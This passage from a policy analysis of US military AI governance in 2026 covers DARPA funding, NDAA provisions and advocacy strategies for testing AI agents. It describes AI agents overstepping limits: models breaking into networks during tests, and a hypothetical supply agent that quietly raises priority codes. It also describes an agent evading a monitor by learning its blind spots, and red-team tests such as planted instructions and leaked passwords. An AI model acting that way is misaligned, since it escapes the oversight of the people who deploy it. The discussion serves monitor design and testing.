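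The rules on who can take part may exclude more safety researchers than the rules on secrecy. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead a project, and all foreign participants, including permanent residents, need approval before their team can present its proposal. National laboratories can't take part, and a non-profit safety group could join only as a university's partner, with the administrator's consent. Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, so an alignment team may have to compete with colleagues in fields such as computer security for the chance to submit its idea to DARPA.

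Researchers could also come to depend on a changing agenda. DARPA plans to revise its challenges every six months. The second cycle has nine challenges in four groups, down from 15 challenges in the first, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. Tracing the origins of a model's code and data was a separate challenge in the first cycle but not in the second, though DARPA may have folded it into another. A laboratory that had hired people for that work would have to find another funder or change its subject.

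The open licence is the best reason to accept the money, since a hospital could use a detector that DARPA paid for. This reason is stronger for a method that finds hidden faults, because it helps anyone deciding whether to use a system, including those who want to stop it. A method for correcting a drone swarm's course in a few milliseconds mostly helps people who have already decided to use one. Researchers who object to autonomous weapons could accept the first kind of grant and refuse the second, though they could not control who used their published code.

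### One proposal written twice

Suppose a university team wants to detect when an AI agent exceeds its instructions, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did when they broke into other companies' networks during tests. The team chooses an agent that finds spare parts for a squadron's grounded aircraft. Its instructions allow it to search the base's stock and request anything missing. But it also raises the priority code on its requests, so that parts meant for another base come to the squadron first. The aircraft fly sooner, so nobody at the base has a reason to complain.

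The team plans to build a separate program that checks each of the agent's actions against a written list of permissions and pauses the agent when an action isn't permitted. The team would submit the project to DARPA under "Enforce Authorized Bounds", a challenge in the second cycle. A charity that funds AI safety might pay for much the same software, but the team would need to change the proposal.

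| | For the military buyer | For the safety funder |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The agent makes a mistake, or an enemy plants false instructions in a supplier's message | The agent knows that it is under observation and hides what it does |
| Whose limits count | The squadron's officers | The officers, plus people whom their orders might harm |
| Data | A simulated supply system with invented records | Open models and public tasks that anyone can repeat |
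| Publication | Code and methods, while results on real squadrons probably stay secret | Everything, including the cases where the detector failed |
| Success | It stops breaches before the parts move, with few false alarms | It catches an agent that understands how the detector works |

Simulated data lets the team publish its work on both versions. Real supply records would help an enemy by showing which aircraft cannot fly. But simulated records may leave out the odd habits of real supply clerks, so the team should ask a few clerks to look for anything unrealistic.

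A detector that usually catches an agent's honest mistakes can still fail against an agent that evades it deliberately. Suppose the detector notices half of all forbidden actions, and an agent that misunderstands its limits commits five of them. If each action has an independent chance of being noticed, the detector will notice at least one in about 97% of cases. But an agent that has worked out which half the detector misses can take only those actions, and the detector will catch nothing. A team that tested only honest mistakes could truthfully report the 97% figure to the department and sell it a detector that would fail against a more capable agent.

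The safety version has the opposite weakness. A detector tuned to catch a cunning agent may block a dozen legitimate requests a day, and a squadron with aircraft on the ground would soon switch it off. The safety funder might not notice, because no squadron takes part in its tests. The military proposal has to count false alarms, so it is a better test of whether anyone would use the detector.

The team could combine the two. Because DARPA is interested in deception, the military proposal could include an agent trained to hide its actions, and a small grant from the charity could pay for publishing the failures in full. The detector would still treat the officers' instructions as the limit, so it would report no breach if an officer told the agent to take parts reserved for rescue helicopters. A second check could compare the instructions themselves with the rules on who may take what. The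 department is more likely to accept a check that reports to an inspector than one that blocks the order.

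## Tracing how Pentagon requirements reach the rest of industry

A Pentagon requirement reaches civilian users through more steps than openly licensed research does. The department writes a rule into its contracts, and a supplier changes its practices to comply. The supplier then finds it cheaper to work that way for every customer than to run two systems. Auditors learn to check the new practice, and standards bodies turn it into a rule that buyers with no link to the military can adopt.

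Some safety advocates count on this. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, the advocacy group says it lobbied for new security rules for military AI, and argues that purchasing requirements give vendors a market incentive to build security in from the start. (The NDAA is the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence act.)

### When a supplier keeps one process for everyone

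Pentagon requirements are likely to spread to the rest of industry under three conditions. The department has to buy a large share of what the supplier sells, or the supplier may give up the customer instead of changing. Somebody has to be able to check compliance, because otherwise a firm that signs and does nothing can undercut one that does the work. And a separate military product has to cost more than one shared with civilian customers.

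Suppose a factory sells 30,000 radios a year to the military and 70,000 to civilians. The Pentagon requires new inspections that cost $2 a radio, and a separate production line for military radios would cost $500,000 a year. Inspecting the civilian radios as well costs only $140,000, so the factory inspects them all and civilians get better radios too. If the inspections cost $10 a radio, extending them to civilian radios would cost $700,000, and the factory would build the second line instead.

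### How a military quality rule became ISO 9000

In April 1959 the Pentagon issued MIL-Q-9858, a standard that required suppliers to run a documented quality programme from design to final testing instead of relying on inspecting finished goods. Conditions in the early 1960s favoured its spread to commercial production. The military bought nearly every integrated circuit that American firms made, government inspectors worked inside the larger plants, and few factories wanted to run separate production systems for military and commercial customers.

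NATO adopted similar requirements in 1968. Britain's standards body published a civilian version, BS 5750, in 1979, and the International Organization for Standardization built on it for the ISO 9000 series in 1987. The department cancelled MIL-Q-9858 in October 1996, two years after Defense Secretary William Perry told his staff to prefer commercial standards. More than a million organisations now hold certificates to ISO 9001, the main standard in the series.

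This is the strongest example for the hopeful view, but it took 28 years, and the Pentagon did not drive the last steps. Companies wanted one certificate to replace separate audits by each customer, and European governments promoted the standard to ease trade. The certificate shows only that a firm follows its own documented procedures, so an AI laboratory could keep perfect records of its tests and still release a model that did badly in them.

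### Why commercial buyers ignored the Orange Book

In 1983 the department's computer security centre, part of the NSA, published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. Government experts used it to grade computer systems from D, the lowest, to A1, according to how well they protected secrets and how strong the evidence of that protection was. A 1987 federal policy required agencies to reach class C2 by 1992. A C2 system makes each user log in and records what they do.

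The ratings never caught on with commercial buyers. The criteria focused on preventing leaks, but banks worried more about someone altering their accounts. Offices were also buying personal computers in huge numbers, so the government's share of the market was shrinking. Digital Equipment Corporation spent much of the 1980s on a system meant to earn an A1 rating, then cancelled it in 1990 because it expected too few customers.

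Evaluators could check compliance, but not fast enough to keep up with new releases. Microsoft released Windows NT 3.5 in September 1994 and got a C2 rating for it the following summer, when the next version was already on sale. The rating covered a computer with no network connection, but most offices used networked ones. An AI lab that replaces its models every few months would have the same problem with a year-long evaluation.

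Some of the Orange Book's ideas stayed in use after its ratings ended. Logins and audit records became ordinary features of office software. An international standard, the Common Criteria, adopted the idea of graded evaluation before the department withdrew the book in 2002.

### What cybersecurity certification has changed so far

By the end of 2017, contractors that held sensitive but unclassified defence data had to meet 110 federal security requirements, and they mostly vouched for their own compliance. According to Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*, companies accepted the terms without spending the time and money to understand and meet them. The Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to add outside assessors, simplified it in 2021, and began putting it into contracts on 10 November 2025. Most outside assessments were due to start a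 year later.

*CMMC for AI?*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, expects the scheme to cover the whole defence industry. The scheme is less likely to spread further, because a contractor can move its defence data to a small separate network and leave the rest of the company unchanged. Firms that complied early gained an advantage over other defence suppliers, according to Freshfields. But the rules may become less strict before they apply in full. In August 2026 the department's Chief Information Officer, Kirsten Davies, took part in a public discussion about "Reframing CMMC", which a caption published by Harper links to efforts to "reduce compliance friction".

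### What Congress ordered in the fiscal 2026 defence act

Congress wrote several AI requirements into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists them by section. The table gives the three most relevant to suppliers and advanced AI.

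| Section | What Hegseth must set up | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| 1513 | A framework for protecting military AI from theft and tampering, which contractors must then follow | Progress report by 16 June 2026, and none for the framework itself |
| 1533 | A team to write a standard way of assessing AI models | Team by 1 June 2026, framework by 1 June 2027, major systems assessed by 1 January 2028 |
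| 1535 | The Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, to plan for AI more advanced than any now in existence | Committee by 1 April 2026, report by 31 January 2027 |

Only section 1513 has a clear route to suppliers. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires Hegseth to amend the defence purchasing rules, or take similar action, so that companies that develop or host AI for the department follow its security framework. The framework must extend existing schemes such as CMMC. It covers source code, training data and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. For the systems attackers want most, the protection must come close to what the government gives its own national security systems.

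Suppliers could confine CMMC's requirements to a separate network, but an AI laboratory would find that harder. If it sells the same model to the department and the public, a thief who copies the weights from the public side has also stolen the military's model. The laboratory must then protect every copy or train a separate military model, which costs far more than a separate network. Protecting every copy would also benefit civilians, because a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards. The framework would not show whether the model itself behaves well.

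The department supplies under 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so it seems not to meet the condition about market share. But it buys from most of the leading American laboratories, and a rule that applies to all of them puts none at a disadvantage. A small customer can therefore have more influence if it applies the same rule to every supplier.

Congress also told Hegseth to weigh the security benefit against the downside of slowing AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, expect his preference for speed to influence that judgment. They urge Congress to check that the analysis takes risks such as tampering seriously.

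Section 1533 would do more for safety if it worked. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the framework to include performance standards, testing procedures and rules for documenting how developers built a model. Much of that documentation can come only from the developer, and a developer that had written it for the department could give it to a hospital with little extra work. The framework must also cover compliance with ethical principles, which the Congressional Research Service takes to mean the department's own. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive that requirement, because it is in a statute.

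The requirements' timing and scope limit their influence on industry. A framework finished in June 2027 would arrive 18 months after the act, while laboratories release new models several times a year. The duty to assess covers only systems with at least 500 users a year, so a planning agent that 300 officers use to choose targets would be exempt, while a popular tool for drafting letters might be covered. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems may be available to only a few people.

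Congress did not name DOT&E to the assessment team or the steering committee, though Hegseth could add it. Stanley, the head of CDAO, leads the assessment team, and CDAO is also responsible for getting new models into use within 30 days. Kane and Chaudhry question whether the department can evaluate AI before deploying it, and report that it missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority projects. If the department cannot check whether suppliers meet a requirement, the requirement is unlikely to change what they do.

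### A committee for AI that does not exist yet

The steering committee has the mandate closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) makes the committee responsible for policy on systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Its strategy must cover ways for people to override such systems. Its co-chairs, Feinberg and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, could act on its findings.

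Congress gave the steering committee no staff or budget of its own. Depending on when it first met, it might meet only three or four times before its report is due, and busy members may leave the work to subordinates. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, pressed Hegseth on the committee in a letter of 3 March (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed, and no announcement of the assessment team is known either. The department doesn't have to announce either body, but it must brief the defence committees within 30 days of setting up the team. The steering committee's report will be easier to judge, because the department must publish the unclassified part.

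### Trump's test methods, and testing without a contract

The joint risk strategy that Trump ordered in NSPM-11, formally the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), is meant to set baseline security practices. The strategy and the standard test methods were both due on 3 October 2026, but no published version of either was known by early December.

The agencies may still have met the deadline, because they had to submit their drafts to White House officials for review before publication, and Trump allowed them to classify the test methods where appropriate. But secret methods cannot spread as MIL-Q-9858 did, because civilian auditors cannot copy tests they have never seen. An unclassified version that omitted the most sensitive scenarios would be enough for most buyers.

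The government can also reach laboratories without buying anything from them. On 2 June Trump set up a clearinghouse through which companies can volunteer to have the department scan their systems for vulnerabilities before release (Military Times, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, 2026). Emil Michael said officials could spend 30 days examining models that might work as cyber weapons, and he thought companies including OpenAI, Google and "even Anthropic" had agreed. In August the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

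The programme depends on companies' goodwill, so a company could withdraw if an examination threatened to delay a profitable release. But an examination before release covers the model that civilians will use as well as the military's copy. It could also produce some of the evidence that the 30-day deadline for fielding new models leaves little time to gather. The scans look for weaknesses in software, however, and a model can pass them and still mislead its users.

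Trump also told agencies to form partnerships with willing companies through the NSA's AI Security Center. These may include joint red-teaming, help with vetting staff and security research that companies cannot do alone. Even laboratories that earn little from defence have reason to accept such help, because they do not want foreign intelligence services to steal their best models.

### New rules for code that AI writes

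The software instruction that took effect on 8 September, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), has a better chance of reaching ordinary companies. It requires teams to treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and review it much as they review code written by people. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, and include that record in the evidence they keep about each product.

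The record resembles a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a guide for the department's developers, describes a draft instruction that introduced an "AI Bill of Materials" covering models and their training data. The final wording looks narrower. It is also easier to comply with, since a team that pays to use a commercial model seldom knows what went into its training.

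These rules have a firmer basis than the six tenets of responsible AI, which are only a memorandum, though the Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive both. The instruction, which came eight months after Hegseth redefined "Responsible AI" in his strategy, also requires teams to minimise and monitor for unintended bias in AI. It does not cover software paid for from research and prototype budgets until that software moves into acquisition or operational use, which leaves out much early work on drones.

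Companies that sell general products have begun to advertise that they comply with Pentagon requirements. GitLab's *The Pentagon wants to know who checks code when AI writes it* explains how customers can use its platform to require a named reviewer and log which changes an AI agent made. The article is marketing and doesn't prove that the features satisfy the department. But GitLab sells the same platform to banks and retailers, so a bank that wants a record of AI-written code can turn on the same features. The department's small share of the market matters less here because GitLab has little to build.

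The human review need not take much staff time. If an AI tool proposes 400 changes a week and a tenth of them affect critical functions, an engineer who spends half an hour on each critical change needs 20 hours a week. A team that is behind schedule can cut those hours by labelling fewer changes as critical, so an auditor should check the labels as well as the approvals.

The record of models is harder to verify. GitLab can log an agent that works inside its platform, but a programmer who asks a chatbot for a function and retypes the answer leaves no evidence. An inspector reading the finished code usually cannot tell who or what wrote it. The record will therefore be most reliable at companies that already control their programmers' tools and least reliable at small firms that do not.

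### Whether permissive terms can travel the same way

Rules that weaken safeguards can also spread this way. The "any lawful use" clause began as Hegseth's order to his own department, and other agencies could copy it into their contracts.

Trump has made it easier for Pentagon requirements to spread. NSPM-11 applies to every agency that uses national security systems, and he asked for a policy on AI in those systems that is as consistent as possible with the rules for civilian ones. Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements. The order to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies also covers subcontractors, so it could affect suppliers that never deal with the Pentagon directly. Allied defence ministries buy from some of the same laboratories and might ask for equal terms, much as NATO adopted quality rules similar to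 the Pentagon's in the 1960s.

Permissive terms are much easier to spread than safety tests. An official can add a sentence to a contract without engineers or laboratories, and a lawyer can quickly check that it is there. Agencies also have an interest in asking for such terms, which give them more freedom with no obvious drawback.

The clause could become standard across government and remain rare outside it. A laboratory can easily keep one usage policy for the government and another for everyone else, as Anthropic did, so an agency's demand for looser terms gives it no reason to loosen its public ones. A private customer such as a supermarket also gains nothing from permission to use a chatbot in war. The greater risk to the public is that a laboratory will sell both groups a single model that seldom refuses requests, because training a second model costs far more than writing a second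 policy.

Safety rules could also spread between agencies. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon's framework to include procedures for using other federal agencies' assessments, and a civilian agency could choose to accept the Pentagon's in return. That would spare suppliers repeated tests, the same benefit that made ISO 9000 attractive to companies. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* lists a proposal by House members to add an AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme to the fiscal 2027 act. The programme could help agencies learn from failures as well as test scores. Until the assessment framework is ready, a civilian agency that looks to the Pentagon for a model contract will find the "any lawful use" clause but no standard test to go with it.

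## Choosing an office to work with and a request to make

An advocate who wants agencies to adopt a standard test along with the "any lawful use" clause has to persuade a particular official to order one. Some offices like the idea but cannot carry it out, while others could but have good reasons not to. The wording of the request should therefore depend on the office.

### From a safety goal to a request

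The goal should be something an outsider could see happen. Nobody at the Pentagon would object to "safer military AI", but there would be no way to tell whether the department had delivered it. Asking CDAO to publish the error rate of GenAI.mil's answers every quarter is a much smaller goal, but the advocate would know after three months whether CDAO had done it.

The next step is to find an office that would benefit if the goal were met, even if its staff never think about misaligned AI. Security authorisation takes months, and Courtney notes that the Army needs a separate assessment when a tool moves from an office network to devices in the field. An official who must deploy new models within 30 days might therefore welcome a test report that every service accepts. But she might drop the test once it stopped saving time, so an office that would suffer if the system failed is a better choice.

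The advocate should then ask that office which document gives it the power to refuse, and when it last used that power. DOT&E can answer both questions, since it rejected a test plan as recently as fiscal 2025. An office that has never refused anything may have seen only good systems, but it may also lack the authority or the nerve to refuse.

The request should also be for something that will last after the person who grants it leaves. Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, took leave this autumn to run the team setting up Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Vincent. Any informal promise he had made about testing at the unit would now depend on his stand-in. A clause in a signed contract would still bind the unit, and anyone could still run a published set of test questions.

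Finally, the advocate should decide in advance what would make her stop, and write it down with a date, because once the work has begun there is always another meeting that might change things. A useful condition is the department failing to do something within its control, such as naming an independent tester by 1 July. She would then withdraw her name and take the request elsewhere.

### Eight routes compared

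The ratings below are judgments from the evidence on each office, and a new Secretary or a new budget could change several of them.

| Route | Interest in the goal | Power | Staying power | Risk to the advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOT&E | Strong, since its reputation depends on finding faults | Approves test plans and reports to Congress, but has no veto | High for the office, low for its staffing | The office agrees but has nobody to do the work |
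| Service test agencies | Fair, and they often test small systems first | Can report that a tool doesn't work | Moderate, because service leaders control them | The results stay inside one service |
| CDAO | Mixed, since it wants trusted tools but counts users | Sets conditions for suppliers and shared platforms | Low, because most of its rules are memoranda or guidance | The department cites her help as proof of safety |
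| Research and Engineering | Mixed, since it funds research and removes barriers | Can fund, refuse or waive | High for the post, low for its orders | The Barrier Removal Board waives what she won |
| Operational commands | Strong after a failure, weaker when they want a tool quickly | Can keep a tool out of their own operations | Low, because commanders change every few years | She learns secrets and can no longer speak freely |
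| Armed services committees | Varies by member | Can start a law, which needs the rest of Congress and the President | Highest | Negotiators drop her text, or one party treats her as an opponent |
| GAO | Strong when Congress asks | Publishes findings and recommendations | High, since recommendations stay on the record | She waits two years for a report |
| Inspector general | Strong when a rule has been broken | Investigates and recommends | High, because the office is statutory | Secrecy hides the findings |

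Safety advocates could easily overlook the operational commands. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to warn them about outdated records before the Minab strike, so they have a practical reason to want that warning tested. A commander can also require a check in her own headquarters without waiting for a new department policy. Her successor can drop the check just as easily, so advocates should ask for the results in a form that other commands can use.

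GAO and the inspector general are better at establishing facts than at changing what an office does. The department agreed to both of GAO's October recommendations on responsible AI but had carried out neither by the time KJZZ published its report. An advocate can still use an audit to show a committee or a commander that a problem exists.

### Whether to work with the department at all

Supporters of engagement see the department as a natural ally because it is used to testing equipment and holding people responsible for it. Nguyen, who led responsible AI at the NSA, makes a version of this case in his half of the assessment of NSPM-11. He reads the new standard as requiring agencies to test AI before deployment, monitor it in use and be able to cut it off as soon as it goes wrong. He also thinks commanders and agency heads, who already have authority over their people, should be accountable.

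Some officers want this too. Courtney, a serving naval officer, proposed making adversarial security tests part of operational testing and certifying AI in tiers. His paper came out more than three months after Hegseth's January orders, so people inside the department were still arguing for more rigorous tests after them. But the testing tradition is strongest in the test offices, and Hegseth has cut the staff of the most independent one.

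Critics object that working with the department gives a hurried programme an undeserved good reputation. An outside safety expert, like the Google employees who opposed classified work in April, may never see how the department uses her work. Horowitz does not tell experts to stay away, but if his doubts about the administration are justified, an expert who helps write good rules may only make the department look more careful than it is.

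Critics also worry that advocates will start to describe safety as a way to win a race. Courtney contrasts the earlier responsible AI policies, designed for peacetime, with the 2026 orders, which he says "demand trust at speed". An advocate who adopts that language to get a meeting accepts that a test must make adoption faster, and she will then find it hard to defend a test that takes two months and keeps a popular tool off the network.

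This objection is much stronger against some kinds of engagement than others. The department gives up something real in return for her support if it lets an outsider's test hold back a system, but it gives up nothing by inviting her to join a panel and quoting her in a press release. She can find out which kind of engagement she is being offered by asking for something that would require the office to spend time or money, and she should ask before she lets the office use her name.

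Other advocates would rather work through Congress. Basumallik and colleagues call the yearly defence act a key opportunity for AI legislation because it is one of the few bills that Congress treats as compulsory. They cite the Nunn–Lugar programme, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. It was first proposed as an amendment to a defence act and grew through later ones. They also think that one or a few members of Congress who keep asking questions can make the department more likely to do what the law requires.

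Nguyen also looks to Congress to write NSPM-11's ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law. Horowitz reaches a similar conclusion out of distrust, since he thinks accountability works only if officials respect checks and balances. The two former officials differ about the memorandum, so their agreement about Congress is a good argument for this route. But members of Congress also want AI in the field quickly, and they can hold up a defence bill over matters unrelated to AI.

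### What the fiscal 2027 defence bill would do

This year's bill shows how that happens. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June by 44 votes to 12 (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The Senate committee approved its version about a week later by 18 votes to 9 (MeriTalk, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*). The table compares the two committees' AI proposals.

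| Subject | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A central list of test sites and regional test hubs, in a subcommittee's text | DOT&E made responsible for testing autonomous weapons |
| Autonomous weapons | The department updates its own directive | Senior reviews and the meaning of human judgment go into law |
| Failures | A programme to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities | A store of data on failures and near misses |
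| Faster use | A framework for deploying AI models quickly on shared platforms | A department-wide system for deploying AI agents |
| Suppliers' own usage limits | No provision reported | No provision reported |

The proposals to speed up adoption could matter as much for safety as those on testing. The House framework would cover the governance, security authorisation and deployment of models, so whoever writes it would have to decide what requirements a model must meet before staff can use it. The Senate's system for agents would require a similar decision. If either proposal becomes law, an advocate could ask the officials who write the detailed rules to include a test.

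Both committees want the department to track AI failures. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DoD*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, calls the House programme a potentially significant milestone in federal AI governance if Congress enacts it. The record would be more useful if it included cases of AI agents breaking rules, which Trump's definition of an incident could miss.

The Senate committee did not adopt all of the senators' proposals on autonomous weapons. Its ban covers any decision to launch a nuclear weapon but not the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to prohibit, according to Liang. The committee's version also offers less specific protection against domestic surveillance than other Democratic bills did.

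The history of the Senate text is encouraging for anyone with a proposal. The text follows a bill that Reed and Coons introduced on 8 June, two days before the committee finished its draft, according to Liang. It also takes a good deal from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced on 4 June. Committee staff could hardly have written the sections in two days, so they had probably seen the ideas much earlier. The Republican majority accepted the language into the committee's bill even though the sponsors were Democrats.

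No provision that reporters have described would determine whether a supplier may limit how the department uses its AI. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) finds lawmakers setting up frameworks for supply chain risk, which is a separate issue. Unless the final text adds such a provision, the dispute between Anthropic and the department will stay with the courts, whose rulings on the two penalties conflict. Congress does not appear to be answering Nguyen's question of who should draw the line on lawful use.

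After the committees finished, the bill became part of the argument over the war with Iran. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 in favor of beginning debate, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its version on 22 July. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, gives the vote as 216 to 212, while MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives 219 to 206. Democrats mostly voted against it because they did not want to support the war. House leaders also tied the bill to the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification rules.

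By early December a deal was close. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first step towards a vote on a package that would fund the government past 11 December and might include the defence act. He hoped to release the text that weekend, according to Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*. But some Democrats still wanted a provision to cut off money for the war. No published report had shown which AI sections negotiators had kept.

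The Autonomous Warfare Command faces similar uncertainty. The Senate committee supported a separate command for autonomous systems, but the House committee's chairman has signalled doubts, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the money to start the command is supposed to come from a reconciliation bill that may never pass. Hegseth may therefore have to ask the new Congress for help in 2027, and its members could demand independent testers in return.

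An advocate reading the final text should check whether the senior reviews of autonomous weapons became law, whether Congress funded DOT&E's new work, how the text defines an incident, and what penalties it includes. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has two sections limiting travel funds for Emil Michael's office, and another that withholds money until the department reports on and revises its software pathway. Field notes that the Senate bill often restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Such limits may influence officials who would ignore a letter from Congress.

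### Asking CDAO to test AI agents first

Suppose an advocate wants independent testing of AI agents before they get access to operational networks, the systems the military uses for its live work. She asks for a rule that before an agent gets an account on such a network, testers from outside the office that built or bought it must run it in an isolated copy of the network and record every unauthorized action it takes.

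For an agent that schedules fuel deliveries, the testers might plant a message from a supplier telling the agent to change a delivery address. They might withdraw one of its permissions halfway through a job, or leave a password in a shared folder to see whether the agent uses it. The agent could fail these tests even if it delivered all the fuel on time.

CDAO is a sensible place to start because it already has related duties. Congress ordered it to lead a task force on sandboxes where staff can try AI tools. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the law gives little detail on how a successful system should move from the sandbox into real operations, and her test would fit at that point. CDAO also leads the team that must write the department's assessment framework. That team has until 1 January 2027 to name leads for specialised areas, and she could ask for one of them to cover agents.

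CDAO could object that GenAI.mil already has more than 60,000 agents, too many to test. She can answer that most of them probably only search documents and draft text. If one in 50 can change records or send messages outside the portal, 1,200 agents would need the test. If they come from 40 common designs and a team needs five working days for each design, five teams could finish in eight weeks. The one in 50, the 40 designs and the five days are invented, so her first request should be for the real figures.

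Officials may also say that security authorisation already covers this. Authorisation mainly concerns how well software resists intruders, but an agent with a valid account can do damage without anyone breaking in. Officials will also mention the 30-day deadline for new models. She can answer that a single test report, accepted by every service, could replace several separate reviews, but she should not promise that the test will always save time.

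She can compromise on some points. Agents with read-only access could skip the test. An urgent operation could use an untested agent if a named official signs a waiver with an end date. CDAO could keep the details secret if it published how many agents it tested and how many it held back. She should not accept testers from the office that wants the agent, or tests that start after the agent has its account, because either would remove the protection she asked for.

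Even a good agreement could fail later. The Barrier Removal Board could waive the test, since only CDAO's own rule would require it, or Stanley's successor could drop it. A builder could get a harmless agent approved and then give it new permissions, so each change of permissions should require a new test. CDAO might also run out of testers, since its Responsible AI Division is already short of staff. The service test agencies could lend testers if their commanders agreed.

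The test could also become a formality. If each of the 40 designs independently had a 10% chance of a fault that the testers could detect, all 40 would pass only about 1.5% of the time. A perfect record might mean that the designs are unusually good, but the testers should also slip in an agent with a deliberate fault, and if it passes, the test is too easy.

She could plan to withdraw her support six months after the first test if CDAO could not tell her how many agents had received accounts without being tested, or if the department praised the arrangement in public while refusing to give any figures.

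### Taking the same request to Congress

It is too late to add the request to the fiscal 2027 act, so she would aim for fiscal 2028. The committees wrote this year's bills in early June, and staff had probably settled much of the text before then, so she should send the committees a draft early in 2027. If Congress passes the act in December 2027 and gives the department 180 days to write the rule, the test would begin in mid-2028. CDAO could order the test within a few weeks.

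The new Congress may be more willing to listen. Democrats will control both chambers and have promised close oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). This would help her only if the request does not become a Democratic cause, because Trump would still have to sign the act. A Republican co-sponsor who wants American agents to resist Chinese manipulation would help more than another Democratic one.

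Her draft could amend the assessment framework that Congress ordered last year. That law covers systems with at least 500 users a year. She would extend it to every agent that can act on an operational network and require testers from outside the sponsoring office. For waivers, she could copy section 1061 of the same act, which requires written notice to Congress within 30 days when officials waive the senior reviews of autonomous weapons. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the system and the expected duration. Lawmakers have already accepted that wording once, so they have less reason to oppose it.

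The department would probably object that a law cannot keep up with AI. Basumallik and colleagues take this problem seriously, because standards written into a statute may soon be out of date and hard to change. Her draft should therefore put the duty to test and the testers' independence into law, and let the department choose how to test. Suppliers might complain about delays or exposure of their products' weaknesses, but an unclassified count of failures need not name any product.

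Negotiators will probably offer her something smaller. An expiry date would be acceptable, since the team that writes the framework is due to close at the end of 2030. A pilot on one network would be useful if the law specified who receives the results. A study of whether testing is feasible would be a poor result, because the department could spend a year on it while agents continued to get accounts.

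The request could still disappear in the final negotiations. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the chip maker Nvidia, with White House support, got a measure by Senator Jim Banks that would have given American companies first claim on advanced AI chips removed from last year's defence package. Banks returned with a different bill, and this month congressional leaders approved it for the package. An advocate should plan for at least two attempts and choose a sponsor who expects to stay. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Mike Rogers, who chairs the House committee, will not try to remain its top Republican in the new Congress, so a request that relied on him would need a new sponsor in January.

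Passing the law would not guarantee that the tests happen. The defence act authorises spending, but a separate law provides the money, and the department may miss a deadline without any public sign. Her sponsor could ask for a briefing before the deadline and, if the department missed the deadline, propose limiting its travel funds in the next year's bill. If the tests had still not begun by then, a GAO review would give the committee evidence for stricter language.

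The CDAO pilot could help this second route by showing how long the tests take and what faults they find. It could also hurt, because officials might tell Congress that a law is unnecessary now that CDAO tests agents voluntarily. Before the first test, she should therefore ask CDAO to agree in writing to give committee staff the results, including the number of agents that failed. If CDAO refuses, she should take her draft to Congress without waiting for a pilot.
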